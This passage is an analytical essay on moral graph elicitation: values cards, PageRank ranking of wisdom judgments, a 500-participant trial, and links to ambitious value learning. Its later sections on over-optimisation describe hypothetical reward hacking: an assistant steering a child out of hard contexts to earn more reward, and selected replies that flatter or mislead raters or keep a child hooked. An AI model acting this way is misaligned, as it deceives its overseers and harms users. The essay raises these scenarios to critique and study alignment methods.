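The participant reads the story alongside the two cards and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person in the story became wiser. Each participant judges three stories, which the software chooses because they are similar to the participant's own value.

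These stories are not neutral, because Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the prompts so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could also affect the results. In this example, the first answer turns discipline into a means to something else, which makes it easy to replace with a better means, but the interview was supposed to have removed anything that was merely a means. Someone who thinks self-control is part of a good life might not accept that discipline is only a means. The story is also about an adult's hobby, so a reader could agree that the narrator became wiser but doubt that astronomy has much to do with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework.

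The question participants answer also differs from the definition. The definition concerns what a person no longer needs in their own choices, whereas participants judge a fictional stranger and use "wiser" in whatever sense they ordinarily give it. Klingefjord and colleagues say the stories make participants more likely to use the word as the researchers do, though they do not guarantee it. But asking about a stranger lets participants judge changes they have never been through, and the story gives them a reason to consider before they vote.

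### From judgments to arrows

The software adds an arrow, or edge, to the graph only when enough participants agree on a wisdom judgment. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial (October 2023), describes two tests. The first discards an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. The second discards one if the answers vary too much, even when few people reverse the direction.

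The report measures this variety by entropy, which is low when most people give the same answer:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who give each answer. The report counts four possible answers: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, a parallel or unrelated concern, and unsure. If eight out of ten people see an increase, one sees a parallel concern and one is unsure, the entropy is about 0.9 bits. If the answers were spread evenly over all four options, it would be 2 bits, the maximum. The report does not state how low the entropy has to be. The 2024 paper describes the rule more simply, as agreement by a majority.

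Formally, Klingefjord and colleagues define a moral graph as a collection of five sets:

G = (S, C, U, V, E)

S contains the scenarios, such as the message about homework. C contains the moral contexts, which are short phrases that a language model extracts from the scenarios, such as "when advising someone in distress". U is the set of participants, V the set of values cards that remain after merging, and E the set of edges. The whole procedure is then a function that takes scenarios and people as its input and returns the rest:

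MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

Each edge applies only in its context. The edge from discipline to curiosity applies when motivation is an issue, and it implies nothing about, for example, a child who runs into the road. A scenario can contain several contexts, and the relevant one may change during a conversation, so a model may use one value at the start and another when the user begins to panic.

The paper leaves unclear whose judgment an edge represents. The formal definition describes each edge as a single user's view that one value is wiser than another, but elsewhere the paper describes an edge as broad agreement among participants. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier design that the Meaning Alignment Institute published in August 2023, kept individual views separate from the combined result. Each edge was one person's vote, and a separate set of votes recorded which considerations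 people thought a model should use for each prompt. A later calculation would then combine both kinds of vote into a list of the wisest considerations.

### How the graph picks a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages by the links between them. They reject the simplest calculation, counting votes, because people live in different circumstances and learn over time, so the most popular value may be one that some people have already outgrown. They say averaging values would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

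PageRank scores each card by the share of time that an imaginary reader wandering through the graph would spend on it in the long run. At each step the reader usually follows an arrow from the current card, choosing at random if there are several, and occasionally jumps to a random card. The probability of following an arrow is called the damping factor and is commonly set to 0.85. The reader always jumps from a card with no outgoing arrows.

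For example, let A be Igniting Curiosity and B be Inspiring Discipline, and imagine a third card, D, about helping a child find his own reasons to learn. Ten people judge A wiser than B, four judge D wiser than A, and nobody disagrees with either judgment. The graph has two arrows, from B to A and from A to D.

Every card receives the same amount, r, from random jumps. B receives nothing else, so its score is r. A also receives 0.85 of B's score, which brings it to 1.85r. D receives r plus 0.85 of A's score, or about 2.57r. The scores must sum to 1, so r is about 0.18.

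| Card | People who judged it wiser than another card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| B, Inspiring Discipline | 0 | 0.18 |
| A, Igniting Curiosity | 10 | 0.34 |
| D, the imagined third card | 4 | 0.47 |

A has the most votes, but D has the highest PageRank score. The ten people who preferred A to B may never have seen D. Their judgments still raise D's score, because they raise A's score and PageRank passes most of that on to D.

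The Meaning Alignment Institute defended this kind of inference with a story about three participants. Alice thinks Betty's consideration is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The Institute argued that Alice has shown she regards Betty as wise on this subject, so it is fair to count Alice as supporting Carla's consideration too. But Alice can endorse what Betty values without trusting Betty to compare it with something else. The argument is even weaker for the trial, because participants judged stories about invented people and were not choosing whose judgment to trust.

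The institute recognised a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. Its 2023 design included an adjustable setting for how far to follow the arrows beyond the values that people had voted for directly. At one extreme, only direct votes would count. Further along, the model might become wiser than most participants expected while still, the institute hoped, reflecting their contributions. Klingefjord and colleagues compare PageRank to filling a unique job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. They note that the method assumes wisdom judgments are transitive, so that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, D is wiser than B.

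The paper does not specify a damping factor or whether an arrow with ten votes carries more weight than one with four. In the example, once an arrow is in the graph, its number of votes would not affect the scores. The usual weighted version of PageRank divides a card's score among its outgoing arrows in proportion to their weights, and neither A nor B has more than one outgoing arrow.

Weights affect the scores only when more than one arrow leaves a card. Suppose two people also judge a fourth card, E, wiser than B. Without weights, A and E each get half of B's support, and both score 0.24. With weights of ten and two, A scores 0.27 and E scores 0.18. D comes first either way. A developer who used the unweighted version would count a judgment by two people the same as a judgment by ten, provided both met the conditions for an edge.

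### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the procedure in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% reached a values card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges, about one value for every six participants.

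Each edge is probably based on few wisdom judgments. With three stories each, 500 participants could give at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 per edge even if every judgment had concerned one of the 100 final edges. In its October report, the Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 possible edges with enough votes to consider, and dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. The paper gives a figure of 100 edges without explaining the difference.

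In a survey afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. A language model also rated how ideological each person's first message was, and these ratings did not correlate with how well people felt their values had been captured. That fits the claim that the interview works even for people who begin with slogans, though the interview with the Christian participant shows that people can be satisfied with a card without having understood its use.

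The October report also describes cases where a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values and then both judged a third value wiser. The institute takes this as evidence that disagreements about values are partly an illusion created by ideological commitments. These cases show that such agreement is possible, but the report does not say how often it occurred.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations on pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on those of others. Each had 300 participants, again representative of the United States. One group repeated an earlier study in which the AI company Anthropic had used pol.is to write principles for a chatbot, and started from the same 25 statements. The other discussed the abortion scenario and started from 25 of the first messages participants had sent in the moral graph trial.

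The moral graph procedure scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether participants trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. The scores suggest that people prefer being interviewed to voting on other people's statements, but they are weaker evidence that the moral graph is a better guide for a model. The paper does not report assigning people to the methods at random, and a conversation about someone's own life is likely to feel more personal than a list of statements. The second pol.is group also started from the unedited first messages, while the moral graph participants judged cards that an interview had already refined. Nobody in any group had used a model trained on the results. The institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

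Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values to improve as more people took part, without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. For the abortion scenario, they counted people as experts if they had considered having an abortion. A language model found 60 interviews in which the participant mentioned this. These interviews produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the interviews.

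As more judgments came in, "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when the researchers ranked values by direct votes. PageRank does not use information about who wrote a card, so the value rose because participants' judgments pointed towards it. The method was meant to achieve this, but it is a single example. The value came from about 13 of the 60 interviews, and the paper does not trace the other 19 values that these participants described. An algorithm that favours the ends of chains will also raise some values that have nothing to do with experience.

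The researchers also tested whether cards were useful outside the scenario that had produced them. They showed participants a mixture of cards and asked which would be wise to apply in their chosen scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from that scenario and 38.3% of the cards from others. Klingefjord and colleagues took this as a sign that the values generalise. However, the software had picked the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would tend to bring the two figures closer together. The result could also mean that the cards are rather generic, which would count against the claim that values depend closely on context.

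In another demonstration, one of the researchers played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders. GPT-4 matched each stage of the conversation to a context in the graph, retrieved the winning card and used its attentional policies to write a reply. The values came from the original three scenarios, none of which involves medication. The exchange illustrates how a graph could guide a model without retraining and let a user look up the value behind each answer, but it is one conversation with someone who helped design the method.

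### Larger graphs and other countries

As of late 2026, this appears to be the only published moral graph trial with human participants. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to expand from three scenarios to 100 and recruit people around the world, for about $50,000 in participant and computing costs. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they had sampled only Americans because of cost, and that it was unclear how well the procedure would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They were also training a model on a new, larger graph and expected to know soon whether users would prefer that model.

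A language model would generate the data for the larger, synthetic graph. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord planned to use such data to train an openly available model within four to six months and have paid workers evaluate it. The final report on the grant gives no results. It says the money came from other sources and directs readers to the institute's newsletter. A synthetic graph could cover far more situations than interviews can, but it would lack participants' endorsement, the main evidence for the original graph.

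A project list by the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the synthetic graph as funded and in progress. It also mentions an unfunded proposal for a moral graph on housing policy in San Francisco. No post title in the institute's newsletter up to February 2026 announces a second trial, and many of the posts from 2025 onward are about markets and institutions.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) place moral graphs within a broader programme to represent values with more structure than preferences or plain text have. They rely on the same American sample and describe the broader approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their open questions include whether moral graph elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether the values it collects can reliably guide an AI system in ways users would endorse.

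## The case that wisdom judgments supply the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs normative assumptions to separate what people want from their mistakes, but they did not settle which ones to make. On its most favourable reading, moral graph elicitation is a list of such assumptions with a procedure for applying them. Klingefjord and colleagues do not describe their method this way, and nobody seems to have defended this interpretation in print, so a defender would have to build the case from the method's design and the philosophy behind it.

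### A mistake model for moral graphs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, suggested that an AI begin by asking people how they want their lives to go. Dai made the suggestion in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, in response to a problem Dai had raised there. Shah's definition let researchers place a person in simulated lives with false memories and watch what they did. Dai argued that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values, so the observations might never add up to one utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

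Dai thought the situation might not be so bad. Before learning a full utility function, the AI would find out what conditions people want for working out their values. They might ask for a safe place to think, talk to others and solve philosophical problems, with some help but no strong pressure from the AI. This first stage could produce a partial utility function or, Dai added, "some other kind of data structure".

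Shah restated this as a mistake model in which people may be wrong about anything except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Dai thought this was a stretch and admitted to almost certainly being mistaken even about that. Dai wanted freedom from manipulation only because there was no safe way to let an AI argue with people about their values. Shah agreed that the model was false but thought it could still be useful, because an AI using it might infer a utility function close enough to the true one for the future to go very well.

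Under the corresponding model for moral graphs, slogans, preferences and choices may all misrepresent what people value, and people may hold values they will later outgrow. But when someone judges that moving from one value to another clarified what mattered, or balanced it with other concerns, that judgment would be correct.

| Approach | What may mislead | What the AI trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | Individual choices, at random | The overall pattern of choices |
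| Hyperbolic discounting | Choices between sooner and later outcomes | The same choices, after correcting for the bias |
| Dai's proposal, as Shah restated it | Anything else people do | What people say about how they want their lives to go |
| Moral graphs, on the favourable reading | Slogans, preferences and choices | Judgments that a change of values clarified or balanced something |

Dai's original problem is that if values change with experience, an observer who wants one fixed utility function has to decide which version of the person to believe. A moral graph treats these changes as information, recording them and relying on people to say which were improvements.

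### Five assumptions

The definition of a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies excludes many of the reward functions that the 2018 proof allows. In the greedy pair, for instance, the person wants to do whatever they actually do. Nobody regards paying attention to "whatever I am about to do" as part of living well, so that policy could not appear on a values card. A person who wanted nothing would have an empty card. The definition also excludes addictions.

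However, the definition may exclude too much, because an outcome can matter to people without guiding their attention. Someone who gives to a malaria charity by standing order may care deeply that fewer children die, yet hardly ever think about it when making choices. The definition also gives no way to choose between discipline and closeness, since a parent could write a card for either.

The method then assumes that an interview can reveal these policies. That assumption rules out the possibility that a parent praises closeness only because other parents do. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what a value directs attention to by acting on it regularly, so a rousing speech or social pressure cannot easily make them claim a value they have never acted on. This is plausible, but the chatbot may also ask what an admired person would attend to. A participant with a patient friend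 could describe the friend's value convincingly without having acted on it.

The case depends most on the third assumption, that a recognised clarification is a gain. Suppose a parent used to care about discipline and now cares about closeness. The parent may have learned something, drifted with fashion, or been right the first time and gone wrong since. The parent's behaviour before and after the change fits all three explanations. If the parent recognises the change as a clarification, the assumption implies that the parent learned something, so an AI can discard the behaviour from before the change.

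Under transitivity, the fourth assumption, what counts as wiser does not depend on which two values people compare. This does not follow from the third assumption, because each change of values could correct a real fault and introduce another. A parent might move from discipline to curiosity because routines had become joyless, then to closeness because every evening had turned into a lesson, and then back to discipline because the child never finished anything.

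The trial produced only one small cycle of this kind, and the researchers ignored its edges. They also showed each participant their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that transitivity holds for at least one step. But answering the question did not require participants to compare the two outer values with each other, as a direct test would.

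Finally, the method assumes that a majority settles an edge, which rules out reading a widely shared judgment as one person's confusion. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when this assumption is reasonable. If 15 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, this falls to about 21%. So voting can strengthen judgments that are slightly better than chance, but someone must first assume that they are better than chance.

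### What a judgment adds about the nagging parent

After watching the parent nag, the observer thinks reward function D (discipline) is nine times as likely as C (closeness). The parent then reads a story about someone who used to enforce homework but learned to attend to the child's trust instead, and says this person became wiser.

If such judgments are always correct, a parent who wanted discipline would not have made this one. The observer can conclude that the parent wants closeness and that the nagging is a lapse, perhaps from tiredness. An AI that takes over the evening routine should therefore encourage the child.

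The judgment can help even if it is fallible. Let r be the probability that a parent who wants closeness endorses the story, and suppose a parent who wants discipline endorses it with probability 1 − r. After a "yes", the odds of D against C are

9 × (1 − r) / r

At r = 0.95, C is about twice as likely as D. At r = 0.9 the two are equally likely, and at r = 0.5 the answer doesn't change their relative likelihood. The value of r is a normative assumption. It is also disputed whether a parent's answers could establish it, since answering is itself behaviour.

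An AI would still need scores for its actions. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that people or a language model could rate each possible reply by how well it follows the winning card, which would turn the graph into something like a reward function. On a card about the child's trust, nagging would presumably score badly.

But the graph follows the majority, so if most participants judge closeness wiser, an AI guided by it will encourage the child even if this parent sincerely disagrees. The method therefore revives the attempt to learn what people in general count as an improvement in their values. It doesn't guarantee recovering each individual's reward function, which was the task in the 2018 model.

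### Why a clarification can count as a gain

The third assumption draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who distinguishes values from ordinary desires in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989). Someone who stops wanting strawberry ice cream after lunch has lost nothing of moral importance. A smoker may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes, but that doesn't show that the smoker ought to smoke. Other goals seem to demand commitment, and a person who stopped caring about them would seem insensitive or brutish. Taylor calls judging goals in this way strong evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on this tradition when they require a value to be more than a means to an end.

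Taylor then argues that people can show one moral view is better than another by examining the transition between them. Sceptics assume that this requires a test that both sides accept and that proves one of them right, but deep disagreements usually have no such test.

One example comes from physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. The theory of inertia removed the problem, because continued motion no longer needed a cause, and it explained why their long search for one had failed. A physicist can therefore describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding. The transition runs one way because nobody can tell an equally plausible story about a gain in the other direction.

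People sometimes recognise directly that a change in their thinking removed an error. In one of Taylor's examples, Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that love and resentment cannot coexist. Once he sees that they can, he is sure that he loves her. In another example, Pete screams at his parents and feels cheated. He then realises that he half-consciously believed the eldest child was owed more, a principle he would never have defended openly, and he gives it up.

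Joe and Pete trust their new views because they know what confusion they left behind. This reverses the usual order of justification, in which we call a change a gain because we have already established that the new view is better. Neither needs a complete theory of love or of family duties, because each claims only that his new view is better than his old one. Moving from X to Y is an improvement even if someone later finds a Z better than both. Likewise, a parent can learn that closeness corrects something in discipline without knowing the ultimate aim of parenting. Klingefjord and colleagues explicitly adopt this view, and say it lets them approach morality without a final rule such as maximising pleasure.

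Taylor's argument does not fully support the assumption that moral graphs need. Taylor says that a transition justifies itself if it actually removes a confusion or restores a neglected consideration. But a participant can report only that it seems to have done so, and in the trial that report was about a fictional stranger.

### Values that include other values

A value can also improve on others by balancing them. Suppose one candidate for a philosophy job is more original and another knows more about the history of the subject. A hiring committee might still conclude that the first is better, all things considered. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *All Things Considered* (2004) that the committee reaches this conclusion by relying on a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which includes originality and historical sensitivity and determines how much each counts.

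Many comprehensive values have no name. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950 who compare their bosses' behaviour and agree that some of it is worse, although they have no term for sexual harassment. If people can use a value before they can name it, an interview might help them put it into words.

Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, adds that different conflicts may involve different comprehensive values, so no single value has to resolve them all. This fits the moral graph, where each arrow applies in one context. Chang also doubts that a neutral procedure for cleaning up people's desires can establish what they ought to do, because critics have argued persuasively that such a procedure needs a substantive assumption. The 2018 proof supports a similar conclusion about inferring what people want from their behaviour.

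For the parent, a more comprehensive value might be helping the boy learn to run his own life. It could explain why the parent should insist on homework on most evenings but drop the subject when the boy is upset. Discipline would remain part of this value, whereas in Taylor's examples the earlier belief was simply an error. The difference matters to an AI deciding which past behaviour to discard. If closeness corrected a confusion, the nagging was a mistake, but some of it may have been right if the new value only balanced discipline with other concerns. A moral graph uses the same kind of arrow for both cases, so the AI would have to tell them apart from the cards.

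People can also stitch values together arbitrarily, and Chang offers a way to detect these "Frankenstein" values. Someone who gives the parts of a genuine comprehensive value the wrong weights makes a mistake, whereas someone who changes the weights in an arbitrary one has only chosen another formula. Chang admits that what unifies a genuine value remains a mystery. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her case that rational choice depends on such values. Moral graphs need only the weaker claim that balancing values sometimes exist and that people can recognise them.

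### A conversion that feels like clarity from both sides

The Christian participant in the published abortion interview described a real change of values. They would once have had an abortion, but they had since "matured" in their faith and stopped being pro-choice, and they now felt that they had been thinking mostly about themselves back then. Taylor would recognise this pattern of coming to see a consideration one had neglected.

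Someone else might grow up opposed to abortion and change their mind after helping a frightened friend through an unwanted pregnancy. This person feels that they had been repeating a rule without considering what it meant for someone like their friend. They too have noticed something they had neglected. Each convert can also explain the other's view as a mistake, one attributing it to selfishness and the other to unthinking obedience.

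If both judgments are correct in the same context, each value is wiser than the other. Each is then wiser than itself by transitivity, which makes no sense. So the third assumption cannot always hold.

A defender could reply that wisdom, as Klingefjord and colleagues define it, is relative to a person, so both converts may be right about their own lives. This avoids the contradiction, but wisdom judgments then no longer determine which value a shared model should use. Taylor might reply that one of the two stories would prove mistaken under closer examination, perhaps because only one convert can account for everything the other noticed. But Taylor does not promise this. His essay opens with abortion as a dispute in which neither side seems able to persuade the other, and he accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures. Levy goes further in *Charles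 Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, arguing that all of Taylor's evidence about transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism.

The most defensible reply is to weaken the assumption, so that a change people recognise as a clarification counts as a gain only if they do not also recognise the reverse change as a clarification. The procedure already does something like this, by looking for separate contexts in which each value applies or for a third value that balances the two. If it finds neither, it leaves the values unranked, which Klingefjord and colleagues say happened about 4% of the time.

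Taylor's account suggests a further check, which the moral graph paper does not describe. Researchers could write each story in both directions, show the two versions to different participants, and keep the arrow only if people accept one and reject the other. If participants found both versions convincing, the arrow would reflect good storytelling more than a one-way gain in wisdom.

The participant's card was "Religious Adherence", and the winning value in its part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Both converts might accept this as guidance for a chatbot. It leaves open whether abortion is wrong, which a chatbot may not need to settle but an AI that shaped laws or hospitals according to human values might.

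### Every correction needs a judgment from outside

The method builds in five assumptions, one of them with an exception, but Edelman and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025) that the alternatives also depend on normative judgments, only less openly. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships looks the same from outside whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for such cases by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. But someone has to decide which conditions to exclude and what counts as being fully informed, because the preferences alone don't determine either.

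The problem begins before any correction, because a researcher could ask someone to compare infinitely many pairs of options. To find out whether a person values integrity, the researcher has to pick revealing pairs, such as telling the truth versus being kind, and so must already have some idea of what integrity is.

This argument counters the complaint that moral graphs make normative assumptions at all, but it does not show that these five are the right ones. Edelman and colleagues want a theory to specify the form of values and leave their content open, as a grammar does for sentences. But the form can still favour some content. Asking whether a new value clarified an old one suits values that explain or absorb others. Someone who believes that a child should simply obey may see nothing in that belief to clarify, and would have trouble expressing it as an improvement on anything.

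In a 2020 forum discussion, one commenter suggested that comparing what people approve of with what they do might reduce the assumptions needed to model one person, and that a voting system that accounted for strategic voting might reduce those needed to combine many people's preferences. The commenter added, very speculatively, that robust versions of both would put researchers on the way to a full solution to ambitious value learning.

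Moral graph elicitation has the same two parts, but uses interviews and wisdom judgments instead of actions and strategic votes. Its assumptions are strong, but they replace a much longer list. A developer who used them would not have to specify how tiredness leads a parent to nag, or why anchoring affects the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. The developer would only have to assume that people can usually recognise when they, or someone like them, have come to see more clearly what matters.

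## The case that moral graphs sidestep the problem

A developer could build a moral graph without trying to work out what a parent really wants, even if, on the favourable reading, wisdom judgments help an observer do that. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer trying to infer the reward function behind someone's behaviour, so it does not restrict a developer who is looking for something else.

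### A different question

Klingefjord and colleagues ask which values should guide a model in a given kind of situation, and how a large group could come to agree on them. They judge an alignment target by six criteria, none of which requires the moral graph to match a reward function in anyone's head. The target should be detailed enough to guide behaviour, carry over to new situations, and improve as more people take part. It should also be hard to manipulate, open to inspection, and legitimate, meaning that the people affected by a model recognise and endorse the values behind it.

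To infer the nagging parent's reward function, an observer has to decide whether the nagging is a lapse, but a developer can use the arrow from discipline to curiosity without deciding this. The arrow would not be false even if this parent had wanted discipline all along, because it was never offered as a description of this parent. Klingefjord and colleagues compare their procedure to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where many people work on one shared structure and eventually approve it. People don't judge a Wikipedia article by how well it matches a hidden article in its editors' minds, and by this analogy a moral graph doesn't have to match a hidden reward function.

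A moral graph also does not rank whole futures. A utility function assigns one number to a future in which children are more curious and another to a future in which frightened teenagers get better advice, so it implies how much of one should be given up for the other. Each arrow in a moral graph compares two values within one context, so it does not imply such a tradeoff.

| Part of the definition | Ambitious value learning | Moral graph elicitation |
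|---|---|---|
| An explicit utility function | A number for every possible course of events | Values cards, with arrows that each apply in one context |
| Learned from human behaviour | An inference from what people do, which needs a mistake model | A record of interviews and wisdom judgments, which participants can check |
| Safe to maximise beyond human performance | The purpose of the proposal | A hope for later work; so far the test is whether people endorse the graph |

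Legitimacy matters to this case because it replaces accuracy as the test of success. An AI could infer everyone's reward function correctly and still impose decisions on people who never agreed to them. Klingefjord and colleagues say that researchers looking for the right objective rarely consider legitimacy, even though how they reach an answer matters. Participants' approval is direct evidence of legitimacy but would be only indirect evidence that someone had found a hidden reward function. That evidence is incomplete because Klingefjord and colleagues did not ask whether they had consulted an appropriate group. They also acknowledge that legitimacy depends on what people think of models trained on the graph and of those models' effects on society.

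Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary by their research group, MINT, they concluded that none of the three gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree. Moral graph elicitation is partly a form of crowdsourcing, so the objection probably applies to it too, at least for questions like abortion.

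### The objective comes back in training

The strongest evidence against this view is that Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as something developers can turn into an objective function and approximately optimise. They suggest rating replies against the winning card. They also suggest generating a reply for each value that applies, ranking the replies by the values' positions in the graph, and training a reward model, a network that predicts scores, on the resulting pairs. Both methods give the developer a reward function, meaning a rule that scores replies in context.

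A defender can answer that the theorem still does not apply, because developers construct this reward function from judgments that anyone can look up rather than inferring it as the hidden cause of someone's behaviour. But a function made from values cards can still contain errors, and a capable system that maximises it can make even small ones harmful.

Klingefjord and colleagues also describe the graph as a snapshot of what humans care about, and say their cards are closer than goals or preferences to "what we really care about". This comparison assumes that what we care about exists independently of the cards. In these passages, they seem to be pursuing the old aim of finding out what people value, but by asking people instead of watching them.

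### Do contexts prevent over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation happens when a system pursues a measure so hard that high scores no longer indicate what the measure stood for. Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons why moral graphs may make this less likely. First, each value applies only in its context, and contexts change often during a conversation, so a model is less likely to push any one value too far. Second, constitutive attentional policies are closer to what people care about, so less goes wrong when a model optimises for them. They concede that over-optimisation could still occur within a context.

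Changing contexts may also create a problem of their own. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider a system with a reward function R(s, c), which scores a situation s differently depending on the context c. If the system maximises its total reward over time,

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ), summed over all times t,

it has an incentive to enter contexts that pay well and to stay in them. Suppose a homework assistant earns 0.9 per reply while a child chats about astronomy, but only 0.5 per reply while the child is upset, because distress is harder to handle well. Over ten replies, it earns 9 in the easy context and 5 in the hard one. It therefore gains by steering the child away from talking about being upset, even though each value applies only where participants thought it should.

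Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a system that ranks outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of contexts. Such a system would have no consistent reason to prefer one context to another, though they say it is unclear how to build one at scale. A moral graph already has roughly this form, since each arrow stays within one context. An incentive to change the context appears if a developer adds up ratings from different contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest rating each reply separately, and a model that learned from one reply at a time would not be rewarded for changing the subject. But developers who train agents on long tasks often reward them for the whole sequence of actions.

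A reader raised a more basic objection when the researchers posted their paper on an online forum. The reader admired the work but disputed that attentional policies are less prone to over-optimisation, arguing that a system that strongly optimised its text for high ratings on particular values would have the usual problems, such as an incentive to manipulate the raters. The reader attributed the method's success to the language model that turned the values into text, which optimises for them only mildly because it stays close to ordinary human writing.

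Stronger optimisation can make a manipulative reply much more likely, even when the values card stays the same. Suppose one in every thousand of a model's possible replies would get the top rating by flattering or misleading the rater. A developer who uses the first reply gets one of these 0.1% of the time. A developer who generates 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-rated one gets a manipulative reply about 63% of the time, and with 10,000 replies it is almost certain.

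The cards may leave room for manipulation. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A system under strong pressure to produce such moments could keep a child fascinated with one cliffhanger after another. Its replies might get high ratings even if the child never became curious about anything outside the conversation.

If the reader is right, a model's safety depends mainly on how hard its developers optimise it, and much less on how they write down its values. The demonstration with the parent whose child refused Ritalin would not be evidence that values cards resist over-optimisation, because GPT-4 followed the cards without anyone searching for the highest-rated reply. A list of rules might have worked about as safely.

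The format would still affect how much of the moral reasoning people can read and how much they leave to the model's common sense. Language models learn that common sense from human writing, which is behaviour in Shah's broad use of the term. So developers may avoid inferring values from behaviour partly because training a language model has already done something similar, in a form that is hard to inspect.

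Researchers could test the claim about over-optimisation by training one model on card ratings and another on ordinary preference ratings, under equal optimisation pressure, and comparing how often each manipulates its raters. The 2024 trial could not make this comparison because it did not train any models.

### The move away from utility functions

Even if moral graphs do not prevent over-optimisation, there may be good reasons to stop looking for a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise four views that they call the preferentist approach to alignment. The first two are that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. The other two are that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

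They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not why. A developer who knows only that a parent prefers one school to another has little basis for predicting what the parent would think of a third.

People also cannot rank some pairs of options. Suppose a parent finds neither a strict school nor a relaxed one better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better library would make the strict school the better choice, but often the parent still finds neither better. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two schools the same number, and then any improvement to one would put it ahead.

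One traditional argument holds that such gaps are irrational because other people could exploit them. The parent might trade a place at the strict school with the better library for a place at the relaxed school, then trade that for a place at the strict school without the better library, and end up worse off than they started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the reply works, an advanced AI can be rational without a utility function, and the gaps in a moral graph need not be defects.

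Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. Moral graph elicitation is similar in that participants say what a chatbot should attend to when it gives advice. But giving up utility functions does not remove the need to tell values from errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want AI systems to learn from behaviour, and they cite the 2018 proof as a difficulty. They suggest assuming that people use their limited time and mental effort well, which may avoid the difficulty, although a preference for simplicity does not. That assumption is normative because it affects what counts as a mistake.

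In 2025, Edelman and colleagues grouped several alternatives to preferences under the name "thick models of value". A thick concept both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, whereas "better" only evaluates. A thick model restricts what can count as a value, for example by requiring values to have a certain format, connect with real human practices, serve some function in people's lives, or improve on earlier values. Moral graphs restrict both the format of a value and what counts as an improvement.

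Edelman and colleagues argue that such models can represent why a change was progress. When a society comes to reject slavery, a list of preferences before and after records only the change. They also object to stating values in plain text, because a short principle can support several conflicting actions. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful might supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

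Thick models are supposed to help distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. But Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them. Until researchers can answer that question, a thick model gives little protection against the problem the forum reader described.

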